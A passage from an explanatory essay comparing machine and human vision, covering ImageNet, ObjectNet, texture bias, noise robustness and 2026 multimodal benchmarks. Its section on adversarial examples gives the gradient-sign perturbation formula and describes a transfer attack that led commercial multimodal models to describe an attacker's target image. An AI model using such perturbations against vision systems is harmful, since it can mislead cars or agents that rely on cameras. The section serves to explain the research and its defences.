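Russakovsky and colleagues tested people using a web page that Karpathy had built. It showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs, and the labeller picked five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they didn't know that the right category was on the list, so the researchers relied on two people who practised first. One practised on 500 pictures, then labelled another 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. The other practised on only 100 pictures, then labelled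 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of these errors occurred because the labeller had overlooked the right category.

The 5.1% became the standard figure for human performance. Karpathy produced it two years after his gloomy post about the president's foot.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by four researchers at Microsoft, reported the first error rate below the human figure of 5.1%, at 4.94%. The difference of 0.16 points was well within what chance could produce, since the human figure came from only 1,500 pictures and could be off by about 1.1 points in either direction. The 4.94% also came from six networks working together, while the best single network got 5.71% wrong. Two people working together would have done better too. On the 204 pictures that both labellers saw, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, although this gives the pair ten guesses instead of five.

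Later networks lowered the winning error rate to 3.57% by the end of 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

The Microsoft team achieved the 2015 result using only the 1.2 million pictures that the competition provided, so more data doesn't explain it. They changed the simple function that each unit applies to its input, and they worked out how large the random starting weights should be. With the older starting weights, a 30-layer network learned nothing. These changes improved the architecture and training technique but kept the basic procedure of layers, labels and gradients.

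Beating Karpathy's 5.1% error rate didn't amount to human-level vision, because many of his errors had little to do with seeing. About 37% were confusions between similar breeds or species, and another 24% came from overlooking a category. A person can see a dog perfectly well without knowing which kind of terrier it is. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem or a quill in someone's hand, and Karpathy made no errors of that kind. Another 13% of the network's errors were on photographs with colour filters.

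The Microsoft team cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects. Their system got 38% of the "spotlight" pictures wrong. For one of these, its guesses were acoustic guitar, stage, microphone, electric guitar and banjo, which fit a place where spotlights are used.

### Chairs on their backs

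A guess like "microphone" for a spotlight suggests that the network is using the surroundings as a shortcut. Internet photographs make this easy, because hammers mostly lie on workbenches and chairs mostly stand upright. In 2019 Barbu, Mayo and colleagues removed these cues in *ObjectNet*, a set of pictures people took of their belongings at home. The researchers chose the background, rotation and camera angle at random, so a hammer might be on a bed and a chair on its back. They released no training pictures, so that developers couldn't fit a network to the test.

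Networks that did well on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 points. People generally had no trouble with the objects, according to TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). This was strong evidence that ImageNet scores didn't measure human-like recognition, and it also looked like good evidence that deep learning was a dead end.

The drop depended heavily on how a network was trained. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases like "a photo of a hammer" and picks the best match, so it needs no ImageNet labels. Its developers, Radford and colleagues, compared it with ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Google researchers later applied a similar method, called LiT, to much larger networks in *Scaling Vision Transformers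 to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023).

| Network | Learned from | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet labels | 76.2% | 32.6% |
| CLIP | Web captions | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| LiT-e (4 billion weights in the vision part) | Billions of labelled pictures, then captions | 85.4% | 84.9% |
| LiT-22B (22 billion weights in the vision part) | The same | 85.9% | 87.6% |

The first two networks have exactly the same score on ImageNet but differ by 40 points on ObjectNet. Both are deep networks, so deep learning as such can't explain the low score.

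CLIP differed from the ResNet in its data, training goal and architecture, any of which could explain its advantage. Fang and colleagues (2022) separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They found ImageNet pictures whose original web captions still existed, and trained some networks on the captions and others on the labels. Captions made little difference to how well the networks performed on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. They concluded that CLIP's advantage came mainly from the greater variety of its training pictures. Network size also helped. The vision parts of LiT-e and LiT-22B learned from the same pictures, and the larger LiT-22B did 2.7 points better on ObjectNet but only 0.5 points better on ImageNet.

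Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories overlap with ImageNet's 1,000, so there are fewer wrong answers to choose from. The last row of the table therefore doesn't mean that a chair on its back is now easier to recognise than a chair on its feet. A stricter comparison in the same paper still shows a gap. The Google team froze their networks and trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labels. The smallest network then scored 80.2% on ImageNet and 46.0% on ObjectNet, a difference of 34 points. The largest scored 89.5% and 74.3%, a difference of 15 points.

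They also found that retraining a whole network on ImageNet raised its ImageNet score more than its ObjectNet score. So part of the original problem was ImageNet itself, because a network trained on one collection of photographs learns patterns that come from how people took them.

### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and his co-authors found a different shortcut by making pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another. One shows a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. Most people call it a cat. A ResNet-50, a slightly smaller version of the ResNet above, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

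Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such pictures and showed them to people and to four networks. They had first checked that all four networks recognised the original objects and textures. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and clicked on one of 16 categories. The researchers then calculated how often a viewer goes by shape when the two cues conflict:

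shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a viewer says "cat" for 20 pictures of this kind, "elephant" for 60, and something else for 20, the shape bias is 20 / 80 = 25%. People scored 95.9% and the ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Until then, many researchers had believed that these networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The cat showed that a network can score highly without doing this. Networks that used only small patches of an image, ignoring how the patches fit together, showed it even more clearly. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of a cat, such a network still had the right answer among its five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. Textures such as fur, feathers and bark reveal much about what an object is, so training a network only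 to lower its loss on ImageNet does little to make it learn shapes.

To test whether the training pictures caused the bias toward texture, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the outlines but made the textures useless for recognizing objects. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture, labels and training procedure were the same as before, so the data alone explains the change. This is a clean test of the second premise, and the result goes against it.

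The new network did worse than the standard one on ordinary ImageNet pictures, naming the object correctly on its first guess 60% of the time, compared with 76%. But the researchers also trained a network on both sets of pictures, then on the ordinary pictures alone. It scored 76.7%, slightly better than the standard network, and was also better at locating objects.

Repainting a million pictures is an artificial remedy, and it would matter little if ordinary progress had left the texture bias in place. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) compared several later networks on the same test and also measured accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, blur and noise.

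| Network | Training goal | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Label 1.2 million ImageNet pictures | 21% | 56% |
| ViT-L | Label a larger version of ImageNet | 42% | 73% |
| ViT-22B | Label 4 billion pictures | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP, one phrase per category | Match pictures with captions | 80% | 55% |
| CLIP, 80 phrases per category | Match pictures with captions | 57% | 71% |
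| Stable Diffusion | Draw pictures from descriptions | 93% | 69% |
| Imagen | Draw pictures from descriptions | 99% | 71% |

ViT-22B is the vision part of LiT-22B. It is a transformer, so its architecture differs from the ResNet's, and it had far more weights and training data. The table can't show which of these three differences mattered most. But ViT-22B was still trained to label pictures correctly, so training on labels doesn't necessarily make a network rely on texture.

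Stable Diffusion and Imagen also reached a high shape bias, with fewer weights and less data, after being trained for a different goal, generating images. To use them as classifiers, the researchers add random noise to the test picture and run the generator to remove it once for each category, using a description such as "a bad photo of a cat" or the equivalent for an elephant. They choose the category whose description gives the reconstruction closest to the test picture. Imagen's shape bias was 99%, which matches the top of the 92% to 99% range among individual people in the study.

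Jaini and his co-authors suspect that this works because the noise wipes out fine texture and leaves the overall shape. Adding the same type of noise to a ResNet-50's training pictures raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%, and adding it to the test pictures as well raised it to 78%. However, the network's accuracy on altered pictures then fell to 43%, so a strong shape bias evidently doesn't guarantee good recognition.

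Shape bias also isn't a fixed property of a network. CLIP's falls from 80% to 57% when the only change is the number of phrases used to describe each category. It varies among multimodal models too. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested a range of them and found no clear connection between shape bias and the size of the language model. GPT-4V, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, had one of the lowest scores. So we can't conclude that networks lose their texture bias just by getting larger. Developers can remove it in several ways, but those who build chatbots have had little reason to try.

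### Noise and blur

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested how well people and three well-known networks recognised objects in pictures altered in twelve ways, such as blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. They collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The networks did about as well as people when the researchers only changed the colours. People did better on everything else, often by a lot, and as the noise increased, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle.

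The obvious remedy is to train networks on degraded pictures. A network trained on one kind of distortion beat people by a large margin on that kind but barely improved on others. For example, uniform noise adds a small random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

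The researchers then trained networks on eight kinds of distortion at once, leaving out one kind of noise. On that noise the networks scored 11–14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on it. Nobody could train a network on every possible distortion, because the number is unlimited. The experiment therefore supports Yuille and Liu's argument about combinations.

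An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), suggests that the difference may arise because people see noise as a layer in front of the object, like snow on a window, while a network treats it as part of the object's surface. That would also connect the problem to the texture bias. Consistent with this, the network trained on repainted pictures handled nearly every distortion better, except blur.

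Later networks mostly overcame this problem, which suggests that it was not a limit of deep learning. Imagen and Stable Diffusion come close to human accuracy over the 17 sets of altered pictures, and ViT-22B exceeds it. Other networks trained on very large datasets had already passed people on most of these tests by 2021. On another benchmark, which uses artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, ViT-22B scored 83.7%, compared with 70.1% for a much smaller transformer.

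*VFA* (2024) compared the range of detail that people and networks use to recognise objects. People use a narrow band about one octave wide, so its finest detail is twice as fine as its coarsest. Networks use a wider band, so noise at more scales can interfere. The band narrows as networks get larger and learn from more data, and a rough extrapolation suggests that it would reach human width at about 31 billion weights. There is firmer evidence that further training on the standard ImageNet categories widened the band again, much as such training had favoured ImageNet over ObjectNet.

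Most of the improvement therefore came from more data and larger networks, with some help from a different training goal. But the 2018 result about left-out noise is still a concern. A collection of 4 billion pictures contains plenty of grainy, blurred and badly lit ones, so ViT-22B had probably been trained on distortions similar to many of those in the test. The test scores can't show whether it learned to ignore noise in general, as people seem to do, or just learned to handle a great many kinds.

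Rotation is an exception for the image generators. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Parti were all considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They also had trouble drawing an upside-down dog, presumably because so few photographs show one.

### Pictures built to deceive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered deliberately, rather than at random, to make a model get it wrong. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. Researchers discovered in 2013 that they could fool image classifiers this way almost at will.

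The attack uses the same mathematics as training, but the attacker keeps the weights as they are, calculates how the loss would change with each pixel value, and moves the pixels to raise it:

new pixel value = old pixel value + ε × sign of the gradient of the loss

Here ε is a small number, such as 1 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the sign is +1 or −1.

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If random noise moves every number up or down by 1, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by about 4. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the total in the same direction, changing it by 1,505. A real network is more complicated, but this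 is why a network can ignore a lot of random noise and still fail on an attack nobody can see.

Adversarial examples are probably the best-known evidence that machines see in an alien way, but people are a little susceptible to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) built pictures that fooled a group of networks and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a mask, a meaningless pattern that cuts off further processing. People who had to choose quickly between two answers, such as cat and dog, made more mistakes when the picture had been altered towards the wrong one.

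The alterations in that study were larger than the ones that fool an undefended network, and anyone with more time could see what the object was. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) dropped the time limit and used much weaker alterations, some of only 2 brightness levels. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, such as one of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, although neither looked like a cat.

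The cues that adversarial attacks exploit also affect human vision, but far less than they affect networks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the networks, though. Nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain, so these studies tested people with attacks designed for networks. Nobody knows whether attacks designed for a particular person would work much better.

Engineers can defend a network by attacking it during training and teaching it the right label for the altered pictures. This changes the training goal, since the network now has to be right about every picture within a small distance of the original. The defense helps considerably, but attacks still lower accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten categories. Without an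 attack, good networks get about 99% on it.

They also estimated that with more computing power, accuracy under attack would grow slowly and level off near 90%, and that getting close to that limit would take an impractical amount of computing power. They showed people the pictures that had fooled their best network and estimated that people would level off near 90% as well, because some attacks change these small pictures so much that they no longer match their labels. That leaves a gap of about 16 points rather than 26, even with only ten categories and the strongest known defence.

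Models in everyday use are easier to fool, since developers seldom train them this way. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) describes an attack on commercial multimodal models whose weights are secret. The attackers altered each picture until several freely available networks represented it much like a different picture, the target. They then sent it to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, OpenAI's leading models at the time. In more than 90% of attempts, the model described the target. The attackers had not used OpenAI's models to alter the pictures, so different companies' networks must share many weaknesses.

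Researchers are still working on defences for CLIP and similar models. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) proposes one and cites at least four others from 2025. Adversarial weakness has persisted even as the field has moved beyond convolutional networks, million-picture datasets and reliance on labels. Of all the flaws in this history, it best supports the second premise.

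### The flaws that stayed

The large drop on ObjectNet, the preference for texture and the collapse under noise were mainly weaknesses of fairly small classifiers trained on about a million labelled photographs. All three shrank greatly within about five years, without researchers having to give up many-layered networks or step-by-step training. Anyone who took these weaknesses in 2019 as proof that the method was at fault was wrong about the cause, even if they described the weaknesses accurately. More varied data was the main remedy or a sufficient one for two of the three, which is also what Yuille and Liu suspected about the sofa.

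Despite this success, a weaker criticism still holds, that networks do badly on things their training data rarely covers. This is what we would expect if they improve because their data covers more of the world. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) tested how well GPT-4 and Gemini models could find products in pictures without special training. They found 79–82% of products that are common online, such as AirPods and Ring doorbells, but only 30–32% of specialised equipment that appears in fewer than 500 online pictures.

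Most people couldn't name a rare piece of factory equipment either, so the low score isn't in itself a failure of sight. A better comparison would show a person and a model one picture of the machine, then ask them to find it on a cluttered workshop floor. The newest models are much stronger than these, but distribution shift still lowers their scores. On a set of visual puzzles in *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard versions and 80.6% on non-standard ones.

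The experience gap has hardly closed either. ViT-22B learned from about 4 billion pictures, mostly of different things, with labels from a list of 30,000. It matched or exceeded human accuracy on many tests by training on pictures of far more things than any four-year-old has seen.

The second premise has therefore lost most of its evidence from object naming. Models still need broad experience, and deliberate attacks can still fool them, a weakness that no change of data, size, goal or architecture has yet removed. These attacks matter a great deal to anyone who puts a camera on a car or lets a chatbot act on what it sees in a web page. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because an attacker has to search for inputs that fool the model, and the model may never encounter one by accident.

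## What the best models of 2026 still fail to see

Besides naming objects, people use vision to trace a cable across the floor to the right lamp, or to judge from the driver's seat whether a parking space is long enough. In 2026 several research teams tested multimodal models on questions like these, which most adults can answer within a minute. The models did far worse than people on many of them.

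### Tangled lines and hidden blocks

One puzzle shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core. A winding line leads from each item to one of three coloured bins, and the lines cross. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview described each line's path in words, switched lines at a crossing, and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

The puzzle comes from BabyVision, a set of 388 questions that Chen, Xie and colleagues published in *Baby Vision* (January 2026). They based the questions on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. Sixteen adults with university degrees got 94.1% right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%.

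The models did especially badly at counting the blocks in a pile where some blocks hide others. The adults made no mistakes on these questions, while the best model scored 20.5%. On one type of line-following question, several models scored zero, but Gemini, which is also a deep network, scored 83.3%.

The comparison with children is based on much less data. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from a single school, 20 each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is about four questions on a 20-question test, and a different choice of puzzles could easily change it.

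In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) presented ActiveVision, a set of harder tasks of the same kind. In one task, the model has to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels along it in order. In another, it has to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. To make the images, a program first draws random shapes and curves that can't be described briefly. An image generator then turns the drawing into an image resembling a photograph, such as one of ropes on driftwood. People solve these tasks by looking back at the picture repeatedly.

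The test has 17 tasks with five pictures each. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3 (3.5%). Three people averaged 96.1% and needed about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5 got two answers right without seeing the pictures.

With only 85 pictures, a score of nine is compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 19%. The results for single tasks are even less certain. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17, but that doesn't show it can't do those tasks. A model with a 10.6% chance on every picture would get all five wrong on a given task 57% of the time (0.894⁵ = 0.57), so it would score zero on nearly ten tasks on average. The gap from the human score is so large that this uncertainty makes little difference to the overall result. Zhang and colleagues tested the models before GPT-6 Astra came out, so they are no longer the newest.

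The models missed a larger share of the items when there were more to count. When they read off a sequence along a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and they never got a whole path right. When they compared two panels for differences, some answered "none" almost every time.

### Measuring instead of looking

Zhang and colleagues also let three coding agents write and run their own programs to analyse the pictures. Claude Code with Fable 5 reached 50.6%, Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 37.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 reached 24.7%. The agents did best at comparing shapes, because a program can cut out one shape and measure how well it fits another. They still struggled badly to follow lines, and Codex solved only one of the 25 pictures that tested this.

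In one picture, the agent had to count the areas enclosed by a network of beads and strands. For a connected network without crossings, there is a formula for this:

enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1

The program had trouble telling the network from a cobblestone texture. It found 67 strands and 56 beads, when there were really 77 and 68. The agent's mathematics was right, but the wrong counts led it to answer 12 instead of 10.

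Agents also failed to notice when their programs had gone wrong. In a picture of a hedge maze, one agent's program labeled a shadowed hedge as a path and drew a route through it. The agent looked at the marked-up picture and concluded that the route never crossed a hedge.

The agents took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per picture. Their scores are more relevant than the bare models' for predicting what AI systems will be able to do, since developers can give a model tools. But a robot that has to untangle a rope can't use a system that takes a quarter of an hour to follow it.

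### What a picture implies

Tracing a rope requires patience but little understanding. Karpathy's photograph of the president's foot is hard in a different way, because the viewer has to work out things it doesn't show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 522 questions about pictures and silent video clips. One question is whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and another is why someone stops running after a bus.

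Human writers drafted 3,466 questions, and reviewers rejected most of them. Reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer, it required no special expertise, and a close-up of the right spot was not enough to answer it. Twenty people then scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and 6.6% when it had to guess without the picture or clip. Questions about people's intentions and relationships were the hardest for nearly all the models.

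Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. In 41%, it had failed to infer something the picture only implied, a group that includes cases where it overlooked the decisive clue. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning about facts the model had right. If the same proportions held for Karpathy's photograph, a model would be much more likely to miss the foot than to misunderstand how a scale works.

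Different companies' models also tended to fail in the same way. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of those models did so for the same reason. This suggests a common cause in how developers build or train them.

The researchers used 388 of the questions to compare models that answered directly with agents that could crop, enlarge and otherwise analyse the picture. Across four pairs of model and agent, the models failed 944 times and the agents 759 times. The agents overlooked far fewer clues, but they mistook overlap in the flat picture for alignment in three dimensions about as often as the models did (101 times, compared with 102). A model has to avoid this error to see that the president's foot is on the scale. Enlarging a photograph adds no information about depth, though people can judge depth from the same photograph.

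### Where GPT-6 Astra matches people

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared Astra and five other general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks. Its results look much better for the models.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems with pictures | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Documents and charts | 92.8% | 89.3% |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0% | 95.8% |
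| Reading text in pictures | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| Counting | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8% | 95.0% |
| Visual recognition | 77.0% | 98.9% |

Most of these rows combine several benchmarks, so a high score can hide a weak result on one of them. BabyVision is in the collection, for example, but the table doesn't show Astra's score on it. The human figures come from the makers of each benchmark, who tested different people under different conditions, so a difference of 0.2 points in spatial reasoning is best read as a tie.

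Still, Astra is about as good as people at some visual tasks and more than 20 points worse at others. This doesn't fit the idea that it is missing one ingredient that all vision depends on. Astra does well when it can read or reason its way to the answer, and worse when it has to recognise or locate something.

Astra also has trouble with exact measurement. When it reconstructed a scene in three dimensions from several views, its error was about 2.3 times that of VGGT, a specialised program. But VGGT is a transformer, which is a kind of deep network, so this gap between general-purpose and specialised models can't be evidence of a limit of deep learning. The same applies to estimating depth from a picture, where the best specialised program is also a neural network.

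### Questions that models get wrong

Astra's 82.7% in counting is hard to reconcile with the 27.5% it got in a test from November. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions, such as how many eggs fit into three trays, and Astra's counting score was the highest of the eight. Astra also got only 58.0% on reading text, where Rasheed and colleagues reported 98.1%.

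The model was the same, so the difference must come mostly from the questions. Su and colleagues included a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly. They then removed questions that models already answered reliably. Some categories also came from mistakes people had noticed in earlier models.

This kind of selection can make a small gap look enormous. Suppose a person and a model each answer 10,000 questions about everyday scenes, and the person gets 98% right and the model 95%, a gap of three points. If they make their mistakes independently, the person will be right and the model wrong on 490 questions. On a benchmark made up of only those questions, the person would score 100% and the model zero. Su and colleagues filtered much less strictly, but their filtering also makes the gap look larger.

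The 490 failures would still be real. Someone who relies on the model to describe what is in front of them would run into one about every twenty questions. A benchmark of this kind is good evidence that the gap exists and a useful list of things to fix. It can't be used to measure how large the gap is in everyday vision, because nobody knows how often its questions come up in ordinary life.

The other tests involve milder forms of selection. Seventeen programs generate ActiveVision's pictures at random, so 10.6% is a fair estimate of how well GPT-5.5 does at those 17 tasks. But Zhang and colleagues designed the tasks so that looking at a picture only once isn't enough. Guo and colleagues kept questions on which people agree, which raises the human score. Rasheed and colleagues preferred benchmarks on which current models still had room to improve, so even their relatively favourable results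 may understate how well the models do in everyday use.

The tests also differ in how many people took them and in what counts as a correct answer.

| Test | Questions | People | Their score | Best model without tools | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 388 | 16 | 94.1% | 49.7% | Average of three tries |
| ActiveVision | 85 | 3 | 96.1% | 10.6% | Exact answer |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 | 20 | 93.1% | 53.6% | Every required point correct |
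| HumanSightBench | 2,876 | 3 per question | 100%, by selection | 65.6% | Correct at least once in three tries |

HumanSightBench's 65.6% is the highest score in the table, but its scoring rule is by far the most generous, since a question counts as correct if any of three tries is right. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each try, for every question, would score 65.7%, because it would miss all three tries 34.3% of the time (0.7³). A model that gave the same answer every time would need to get 65.6% right on the first try. Astra's single-try accuracy could be anywhere between 30% and 65.6%, or somewhat below 30% if its few correct answers were spread over many questions.

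Testing only a few people is less of a problem here than where the gap between humans and models is narrow. Three people can't represent humanity, but their scores on ActiveVision ranged only from 94.1% to 97.6%, and no plausible fourth person would bring the average anywhere near 10.6%.

Researchers could better estimate the overall gap by testing models on what people see in daily life. They could have volunteers wear cameras for a day, then pick moments from the footage at random and write a question about each one before showing it to any model. This test would probably show a smaller gap than any of the scores above and be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model in a kitchen.

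### How fast the scores are rising

Guo and colleagues tested several versions of the same models on the same questions, so their results also suggest how quickly the models are improving.

| Model line | Scores, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 30.0% (5.6), 31.2% (6), 46.6% (6.1) |
| Claude Opus | 23.5% (4.8), 30.5% (5), 44.6% (5.5) |
| Claude Fable | 34.5% (5), 40.8% (5.1) |
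| Gemini Flash | 32.6% (3.5), 31.9% (3.6), 39.8% (3.7), 41.6% (3.8) |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 24.5% (1.2), 37.4% (1.3) |

All five lines improved, most by more than the roughly four points of uncertainty in each score. Claude Opus gained 14 points between version 5 in July and version 5.5 in September, or about seven points a month. At that rate, it would reach the human score in about seven months. But this projection assumes steady progress from only two scores, and other new versions brought almost no change. GPT-6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini 3.6 Flash was no better than 3.5.

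The models of early and mid-2026 showed much less progress on ActiveVision. Claude Opus 4.7 solved four of the 85 pictures and Opus 4.8 solved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models may improve more slowly at following a rope than at judging a scene, or they may improve suddenly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

Selecting questions that today's models fail can also make later progress look greater than it is. If researchers remove every question that today's models answer correctly, they remove some that the models got right by luck and keep some that the models got wrong by bad luck. A new model that is no better will then score higher than the old ones did during the selection, because its luck falls on different questions. Comparing old and new models is safest on questions chosen without using either.

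### Three explanations

To answer a question about a picture, a multimodal model first uses a vision network to cut the picture into small patches and turn them into lists of numbers. The language part of the model uses these lists to write its answer. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the model's mistakes, and these explanations imply different ways to reduce them.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the model encodes the picture only once. A person who loses track of a rope looks back at the crossing, and the eye takes in new detail. Attention lets the language part of the model use any of its lists of numbers for each word it writes, but it can't make the vision network encode the picture again in more detail.

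Longer reasoning doesn't help much on ActiveVision, which suggests that consulting the same lists more often isn't enough. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum increased the cost per picture nearly a hundredfold but raised the model's score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times as much on Fable 5 brought no improvement. Either the lists don't contain the necessary detail, or the language part can't use it.

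Agents that can enlarge parts of a picture get new detail, and they overlooked 29% fewer clues in the test by Guo and colleagues. This is good evidence that part of the problem comes from looking only once. The agents' gains on ActiveVision are harder to interpret, because their programs could also measure things, which doesn't require the model to see any better.

Chen and colleagues blame what they call the verbalization bottleneck. They argue that models turn pictures into something like language before reasoning about them, and so lose whatever is hard to put into words. The translation can preserve "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of a line. This fits the example with the coloured bins, in which Gemini described a route that no longer matched the picture.

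The explanation would be stronger if models did better when they could answer without words. Chen and colleagues tested this by having image generators draw the solutions to 280 of their puzzles on the pictures. The best generator got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved a maze. This suggests that words aren't the only obstacle, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the generators were different systems from the models that answered in words, and drawing a neat line is a task in itself.

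General-purpose models can also preserve exact shapes. In tests by Rasheed and colleagues, Astra outlined objects more accurately than a specialised system, scoring 81.3 to 77.0, though it may have used tools in some runs. This result would be very surprising if the design of these models always destroyed fine contours.

A third possibility is that models get little training on such things. People write captions like "ropes on a beach" and hardly ever describe which rope passes over which. Tracking crossings therefore does little to help a network that learns from captions, much as learning shapes did little to help an ImageNet classifier when textures were enough.

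To test whether practice helps, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights on 1,400 puzzles similar to those in BabyVision. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score nearly doubled on puzzles about completing a flat pattern, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but fell slightly on following lines and paths, from 10.8% to 9.6%. So a small amount of practice helped with some weaknesses but not others. Size alone also brought only modest gains. The largest Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion weights, scored 22.2%, compared with 14.6% for one with 4 billion.

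These experiments can't rule out that training on far more puzzles would work, since a thousand is very few compared with the billions of pictures that improved object recognition. The rapid gains between versions of the same model also suggest that developers can fix a good deal through training, but companies seldom publish enough about their models for anyone to tell which change caused the gains.

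To separate the explanations, researchers have to find the step at which a model goes wrong. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) does this for questions that combine sight with factual knowledge. In one example, a model given a photograph of Mukden Palace, in Shenyang, answered that the building was in Beijing. When asked whether it was Mukden Palace, the model answered that it was the Forbidden City, so it had failed to recognise the building. In another, the model recognised a pale tussock moth but wrongly gave the species' origin as the east coast of North America.

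If a model recognises the object but still answers wrongly, the researchers repeat the question with the object's name included. If the model then answers correctly, it had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. The researchers tested four freely available models with 7 to 12 billion weights this way and found failures both before and after recognition. Some apparent failures of vision are therefore failures of memory, or of the link between vision and memory.

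The same approach could work for ropes. Researchers could show a model a close-up of a single crossing and ask which rope is on top. If it answers correctly but fails on the full picture, the vision network can pick up the detail, and the problem is in encoding the whole scene at once or keeping track of the route. If it fails on the close-up too, researchers could train a small extra network on the vision network's lists of numbers to find out whether they contain the answer. If they do, the language part isn't using information it receives.

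ActiveVision's programs can also generate as many practice pictures as anyone wants. Researchers could train one model on millions of them and give an otherwise identical model the ability to request close-ups, then test both on kinds of tangles that neither has seen. If only the second model improved, the problem would be that today's multimodal models encode a picture only once, a design flaw that engineers could fix without giving up deep learning.

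## Whether seeing differently limits what a machine can do

GPT-6 Astra reads text in pictures about as accurately as people do, but its score doesn't show whether it reads in the same way. It is also unclear whether a difference would matter. A machine that works differently might later fail in situations that people handle easily, or it might outperform them. Researchers have mostly compared the mistakes that people and machines make, and have much less evidence about how such differences affect what machines can do.

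### Comparing mistakes

Accuracy counts mistakes without regard to where they occur. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people and networks picture by picture instead. They used a measure called error consistency, which is how far two viewers get the same items wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Its symbol is κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

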